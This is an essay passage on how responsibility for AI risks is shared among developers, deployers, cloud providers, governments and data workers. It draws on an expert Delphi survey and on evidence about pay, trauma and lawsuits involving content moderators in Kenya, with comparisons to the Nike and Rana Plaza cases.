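For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who was responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), but only for risks they knew about.

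Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Users and the people affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. Deployers fell in between for many risks.

Some experts disagreed with this emphasis. One argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy, because they choose the vendors, negotiate the contracts, and decide what data to send, how long to keep it and who can see it. Another compared general-purpose AI to a knife and held users more responsible than manufacturers for how it is used.

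Compute companies were judged to have comparatively little responsibility. The expert who used the knife comparison could not see how to hold infrastructure providers responsible for anything "unless you are willing to compromise entirely on privacy rights". The worry is that a cloud company can prevent discrimination only by reading its customers' data, which in this case includes thousands of people's CVs.

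Others replied that besides renting out machines, these companies decide which models to offer, which bias-detection tools come with them and how much those tools cost. One expert noted that many software developers switch on the cloud company's bias detection and trust it. A cloud company can make such a tool cheap and easy to find without reading anybody's CV, and Microsoft's 2025 review of its own records suggests that it can also investigate some complaints without doing so. The privacy objection is a good reason not to make cloud companies inspect everything that passes through their servers, but it doesn't excuse them from these tasks.

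The ratings are also hard to apply to data workers, because Saeri and colleagues put suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power in the same category. The Nairobi contractor would count as an infrastructure provider alongside Amazon, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of supplier have different responsibilities. They also combined the obligation to act, the ability to act and causal influence in a single rating. A high score for developers could therefore mean that experts think developers caused a risk, can reduce it, or ought to reduce it, and any one of these can be true without the others.

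Only nine participants worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments, so most were assigning responsibility to organisations other than their own. They may still be right, but the results are good evidence of what specialists expect of developers, not of what developers can achieve.

### Do duties entrench the powerful?

One objection to giving the largest companies the largest duties is that it may make them even more powerful. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks, but they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models, the biggest of which already hold much of that power.

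Part of the objection is about cost. Suppose every company that trains or adapts a model must pay $500,000 a year for an outside audit. That is 0.01% of the model developer's $5 billion revenue but a quarter of the fine-tuner's $2 million. The rule might drive the fine-tuner out of business and leave the developer to sell hiring tools itself. Legislators can largely avoid this by basing the duties on company size, or by having the larger companies pay for a shared auditor.

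Exempting the developer would not necessarily limit its power. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a weak rule that applied only to the specialist raised the developer's earnings by about 30% in the equal-split example and nearly eliminated the specialist's. When the companies could also bargain over the split, the developer took about 88% of the revenue and the specialist made no profit. A legislature that regulates only specialists to avoid strengthening developers could strengthen them anyway.

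The more serious part of the objection is that a developer that must police its customers gains a reason, and perhaps a legal excuse, to decide who may use its models and for what. Removing the bot that imitated Dean Phillips may have been justified, but the bot was political speech, and a private company removed it under rules it had written itself. A developer that also sold hiring tools could have an incentive to find violations by its competitors. Large clients that have to inspect their rating contractors might give all their work to a few big ones, because inspecting many small ones costs more.

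However, many duties restrict a powerful company without giving it authority over anyone else. The developer could be required to announce changes to its model in advance, keep the old version available for a year, publish what it pays for ratings, and let outsiders test for age bias. These duties would make the fine-tuner less dependent on the developer and give the raters something to bargain with. Critics of entrenchment should welcome them, since they reduce the developer's discretion.

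The developer probably still needs to police its customers to some extent, because it may be the only company that can stop a harmful use quickly. It then needs rules that others helped write, and its customers need a way to appeal its decisions. If the developer closed the fine-tuner's account over the age gap, the fine-tuner could ask an independent body to check the results. Older applicants could ask the same body why the developer had not acted sooner.

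## Do duties without penalties get carried out? The case of data work

A model developer that could raise the raters' pay can usually choose not to without being penalised. No court enforces Young's duty to reform, the OECD's guidance on due diligence is voluntary, and the EU's due diligence law does not apply yet. Data work is a good test of whether companies carry out such duties anyway, because journalists and researchers have published evidence about it for years and large AI companies can hardly say they did not know.

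### Pay, contracts and secrecy

Much of the evidence comes from Kenya and concerns content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. They are data workers too, because their decisions become training data for automated filters, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025).

Muldoon, Graham and Cant describe earlier conditions in *Feeding the Machine*. A moderator in Nairobi whom they call Mercy had to review a post every 55 seconds during a ten-hour shift. One post showed a fatal car crash, and she recognised the victim as her grandfather. In northern Uganda, they met people who watched footage of drivers' faces to train software to detect when a driver was falling asleep.

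Two newer surveys give figures. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers. The African Content Moderators Union designed the other with Pidoux and colleagues.

| | Survey of December 2025 | Union survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 134 people, most of whom labelled data | 81 people, nearly all current or former moderators |
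| Monthly pay | Most often $200–300 | $500 or less for 72% |
| National average given for comparison | $540 | $590 |
| Hours | 40–60 a week for about half | More than eight a day for 61% |
| Strain | 66% saw graphic material, 45% every day | 86% reported high emotional stress |

Someone who earns $250 a month for a 50-hour week makes about $1.15 an hour. Both surveys reached people through workers' organisations, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. This probably affects the answers about stress more than those about pay. Many Kenyans earn less than the national average, and The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that workers told journalists labelling paid better than most of the alternatives. That explains why people take the jobs, but it doesn't make the pay fair, since Young's garment workers could also have said that their jobs paid better than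 most of the alternatives.

The December survey found no consistent link between pay and exposure to graphic material, so people who do the more harmful work don't seem to get paid more for it. The harm can be severe. The Next Web reports that 81% of 144 moderators assessed by a psychiatrist for a lawsuit showed severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. They are not a random sample, but the proportion is very high even for people who had reason to sue.

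Short contracts make it risky to complain, because a worker on a three-month contract depends on her manager's goodwill for renewal four times a year. Of the 63 people who told the union how long their contracts lasted, 24% had contracts of less than three months and 11% had no contract. Nearly all of the shortest contracts were at Sama, the San Francisco-based contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi until 2023. In the same survey, 83% of those who answered said they had feared reprisals for speaking up, and 67% mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

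Other data workers have no employer to complain to. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who find small tasks on global online platforms, which treat them as independent providers.

AI companies now also buy expert work, such as model answers written by lawyers or code graded by programmers. This work can pay well, but it isn't necessarily secure. Mercor said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, which supplied people to rate Google's AI answers, had dismissed more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28–32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18–22 for similar work. A lawyer who loses such a job can usually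 find other work, so she depends much less than a rater in Nairobi on others fulfilling their duties voluntarily.

### How contracts pass costs down

Outsourcing lets AI companies benefit from data work without having to supervise the workers or set their wages, as *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) observes. The client agrees on a price with the contractor, which has to pay the workers out of that amount.

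A low price isn't always the main reason for low wages. In January 2023, Time magazine reported on contracts under which Sama labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover buildings, managers and staff benefits. But doubling a $2 wage would have added only 16% to OpenAI's bill, even if Sama had passed on the full increase. Either company could probably have afforded the raise, but each could say that the other was responsible for pay.

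Contracts also pass down the risk that the client will stop buying. Telus, a Canadian company, cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its moderation contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a smaller union is suing both companies and alleges retaliation, because more than half of those affected had begun legal action over pay discrimination. When Meta ended a contract with Sama in 2026, 1,108 people in Nairobi got six days' notice, again from the contractor rather than from Meta.

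### Codes, scores and newspapers

Voluntary codes impose the lightest duties on companies. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines for buying data work in 2021 and 2022. Under the guidelines, clients should pay at least a local living wage, try out each task before launching it, give clear instructions, and let workers report problems. DeepMind tested the guidelines on its own projects. But clients face no penalty for ignoring them, and few publish what their contractors pay, so outsiders usually can't tell which clients follow the guidelines.

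Scoring by an outside body makes some of this visible. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Pidoux and colleagues report that Fairwork found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama. Sama's managers discussed the findings with Fairwork and said they would improve conditions. Pidoux and colleagues think the problems have persisted, and cite the continuing lawsuits as evidence. The older suits are weak evidence because they concern events before Fairwork's report, but workers made similar complaints in a new suit in 2026.

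A Fairwork score puts pressure on the contractor, although the client often has more power to change working conditions. Pidoux and colleagues cite research which found that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when a third party intervenes, particularly a client that demands it. The scores would therefore have more effect if large clients refused to buy from companies below a certain score. Otherwise, a contractor that spends money to improve its score may lose business to a cheaper one.

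Press coverage has produced faster results. In February 2022, Time published accounts from Sama's moderators of widespread trauma, alleged union-busting and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell. Within weeks, Sama announced pay rises of 30–50%. No court had ordered the rises, so Sama carried out part of its duty without a legal penalty, though it had a reputation as an "ethical AI" company to protect.

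The longer-term result was less encouraging. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. It cut about 200 jobs but kept its contract to label data for Meta, according to Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*. Sama's exit from moderation ended the bad publicity about current conditions but did nothing for the people the work had already harmed.

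The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. In February, Sama's labellers told two Swedish newspapers that they had to review Meta smart-glasses footage of wearers undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama gave notice to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Sama says Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes the real standards were "standards of secrecy", an allegation Meta has not addressed.

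If Wambalo is right, the episode would support Sharma's view that powerful companies deliberately maintain the exploitation of data workers. The timing gives Wambalo's claim some support, but Meta might also have left out of concern for its users, because Sama's staff had disclosed private footage. Whatever Meta's reason, what happened to Sama's staff could discourage other data workers from talking to journalists.

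The official response was quick but mostly concerned people other than the workers. Britain's privacy regulator wrote to Meta, Kenya's opened an investigation, and an American law firm sued on behalf of customers. All three actions were about the privacy of people who bought the glasses or appeared in the footage. Press exposure seems to help workers most when the story is about their pay and the company wants to protect its reputation and keep its contract.

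### The lawsuits in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, lost his job in 2019 after leading more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. In March 2023, after Sama closed the moderation centre, more than 180 of his former colleagues sued over their dismissal. They also say Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The companies deny wrongdoing.

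Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes most of the rulings. The later ones appear in The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*, Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) and Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The labour court refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case |
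| June 2023 | In the second case, the court orders Meta to provide psychiatric and other medical care while the case continues |
| August–October 2023 | The parties try mediation, which fails |
| December 2023 | The court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
| January 2024 | The court lets Motaung serve papers on Meta in the US and Ireland |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals in both cases |
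| 2025 | The labour court refuses to wait for Meta's petition to the Supreme Court |
| February 2026 | The court postpones rulings in both cases |
| April 2026 | The court orders a Meta official and others to appear for cross-examination, with a date for the full hearing still to come |

Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In Motaung's case, the judge accepted that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. In the second case, a judge went further and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Under these decisions, a foreign company can't keep itself out of a Kenyan court simply by hiring through a contractor, though Meta has asked the Supreme Court to overturn this.

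The judge's reason could discourage clients from checking on their contractors. If control over the work makes a client an employer, a client that inspects its contractor's offices, checks payslips and arranges counselling gives claimants more evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to do less. One way to avoid this would be to make large clients liable for failing to check as well, so that they gain nothing by not checking.

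The moderators have won almost every argument about jurisdiction but still have no decision on their main claims, four and a half years after Motaung sued. In a 2024 article for Tech Policy Press, one of them wrote that Meta "simply ignores" its defeats. By contrast, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay American moderators $52 million, less than two years after the first of them sued, according to Newsday. Meta could not claim that an American court had no power over it, which may explain much of the difference. A legal penalty therefore does little for workers if the company can spend years disputing which court may impose it.

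*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that workers from the smart-glasses project have also sued. They want the court to cancel their secrecy agreements and award them 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. One says that when he objected to reviewing sexual footage, the company gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Another filed an exit form that forbade him to talk about the work for five years. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing companies.

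Kenya's government could write such rules, but it also wants the jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that this has effectively put the government on Meta's side. Young described the same problem in the clothing industry.

### What happened in the clothing industry

Clothing companies have faced such complaints for longer, so researchers know more about what changed their behaviour. Nike, like other brands, at first denied responsibility for its suppliers' factories. It adopted a code of conduct in 1992, but reports of abuse and the campaign against the company continued. In May 1998, its chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised a higher minimum age for workers, cleaner air in the factories and a role for independent monitors,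 but not higher wages.

Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse measured the campaigns' effects in Indonesia in "Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism" (2010). Real wages rose much more at factories activists had targeted than at others. Investment and profits fell at the targeted factories, and small factories became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant overall job loss. Their study is better evidence than either side had in the dispute over blame. Barry and Ferracioli thought that accusing Nike had helped the workers, and in Indonesia it apparently did. Young's fear that accusations would only make companies defensive looks exaggerated for firms with famous brands.

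Nike's monitoring had more mixed results. Richard Locke and colleagues examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers between 1998 and 2005. Conditions had improved at some factories but stagnated or deteriorated at many others. Inspectors can find a locked fire exit, but the factory still has to meet the same prices and deadlines afterwards. Unless the buyer changes those terms, a supplier has a strong reason to do only what inspectors will notice at the next audit.

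Voluntary audits did not prevent the collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, on 24 April 2013, which killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited some of the factories inside without checking the structure. Workers saw cracks in the walls the day before the collapse, and managers ordered them back in.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their reports. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and one of the two brands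 settled for $2.3 million. By the end of the five years, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

The binding contract may not fully explain why the Accord's factories made repairs. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed a rival scheme called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions were not parties to it and had no comparable right to take brands to arbitration, yet the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by 2018. The Alliance covered fewer factories and reported on its own work, so the two schemes' percentages don't show which was better. Both schemes inspected every factory they covered and cut off those that would not make repairs, and this threat probably led to many of the repairs. The Accord's right to arbitration mattered because it let workers' representatives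 act against the brands themselves.

Neither scheme tried to raise wages. Repairing a building has a known cost and an end point, whereas higher pay is a monthly cost that gives buyers a lasting reason to go elsewhere. Data work can also relocate faster than sewing. So the Accord is an encouraging precedent for limiting exposure to graphic material and providing proper counselling, but a less certain one for raising pay.

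A similar contract for the hiring chain might commit the model developer and the fine-tuner to minimum pay for raters, a daily limit on disturbing material, and an end to clauses that forbid workers from discussing their conditions. It should also require several months' notice before either company moves the work. Otherwise, a client could escape the contract's costs by changing contractors, as happened in Nairobi in 2023. The fine-tuner could not afford much of this alone, so the contract would work better if the fine-tuner's competitors signed too.

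The brands signed the Accord because of public pressure from unions, campaigners and customers, though no law required them to. Few of the people applying that pressure would have been penalized for doing nothing, so people acting on an unenforced duty helped to create an enforceable one. This is roughly how Young thought reform happens. But most of the brands signed only after a building collapse killed more than a thousand people, and moderators' trauma doesn't attract as much attention as such a disaster.

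### Do data workers share the duty?

Young's reasons for giving garment workers a share of the responsibility also apply to data workers. They have a strong interest in change, and they know things that outsiders don't, as the workers at Rana Plaza knew about the cracks in their building. Solidarity should also include the people it is supposed to help.

The union's study drew on such knowledge. Union members helped map 17 outsourcing companies that serve mainly North American and European clients. This would have been much harder without them, because the companies change names and sometimes describe data work as "call centre services". The members also adjusted the questionnaire's pay brackets to local salaries. Workers can sometimes obtain evidence through European law too. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) relies on the EU's data protection regulation, which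 gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them.

The philosopher Ashwini Vasanthakumar makes the argument from knowledge more precise. Victims may have a duty to warn others because they are often the first to realise that something is wrong and who else is in danger. A Kenyan moderator says in court papers that nobody told him at his interview what the job involved. On his first day he watched a video of militants murdering five men. Someone who had already done the job could have warned him.

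Carol Gould's charge that Young comes close to blaming victims is stronger when speaking up is dangerous. Motaung lost his job after he tried to organise. Many of Sama's moderators came from other African countries, and losing their jobs left them without work permits. A moderator who testifies may also have to describe in detail the videos that made her ill.

A data worker who warns other people may break a confidentiality agreement, while someone who wakes the neighbours risks almost nothing. The company wrote that agreement, so it can hardly complain that its workers failed to speak. A manager at the client can ask about conditions without losing her livelihood, and the client can delete the secrecy clause from its contract with the contractor. If the duty to speak depends on how much a person risks by speaking, the manager and others at the client should act before the workers do.

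Apel's theory leads to a similar answer. Buddeberg explains that for Apel, people affected by an action share responsibility for it, according to their power to act, because they can influence it by accepting or criticising it. A rater on a three-month contract therefore has a very small share, which may grow after she leaves. Of the 81 people who answered the union's questionnaire, 67 were unemployed, and Pidoux and colleagues suggest that former workers may be more willing to talk. This fits Gunnemyr's view that people have no responsibility until they get a reasonable opportunity to act. A five-year gag in an exit form takes away much of that opportunity just as workers gain it by leaving.

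More than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI founded a union in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Pidoux and colleagues, five of whom belong to the union, write that data workers object to their conditions, not the work itself, and want recognition as skilled workers. Some data workers have sued, given interviews and helped to write research, and have often suffered considerably for it.

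These activists show that data workers can lead a campaign, but their example doesn't mean that a colleague who kept quiet to feed her children did anything wrong. Their complaints are mainly about companies and governments, which have much more power to change the conditions. Young's claim is most convincing when it is about what other people owe the workers, which is a real say in any reform. It also implies some modest duties between workers, such as not helping a manager identify the colleague who spoke to a newspaper.

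The law can make it reasonable to ask more of workers by making it safer for them to act. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces. If employers respect the ruling, a rater could join a union with less fear of losing her contract. Her colleagues could then fairly ask her to pay her dues and vote on a pay claim. That would have been a lot to ask of Motaung's colleagues in 2019.
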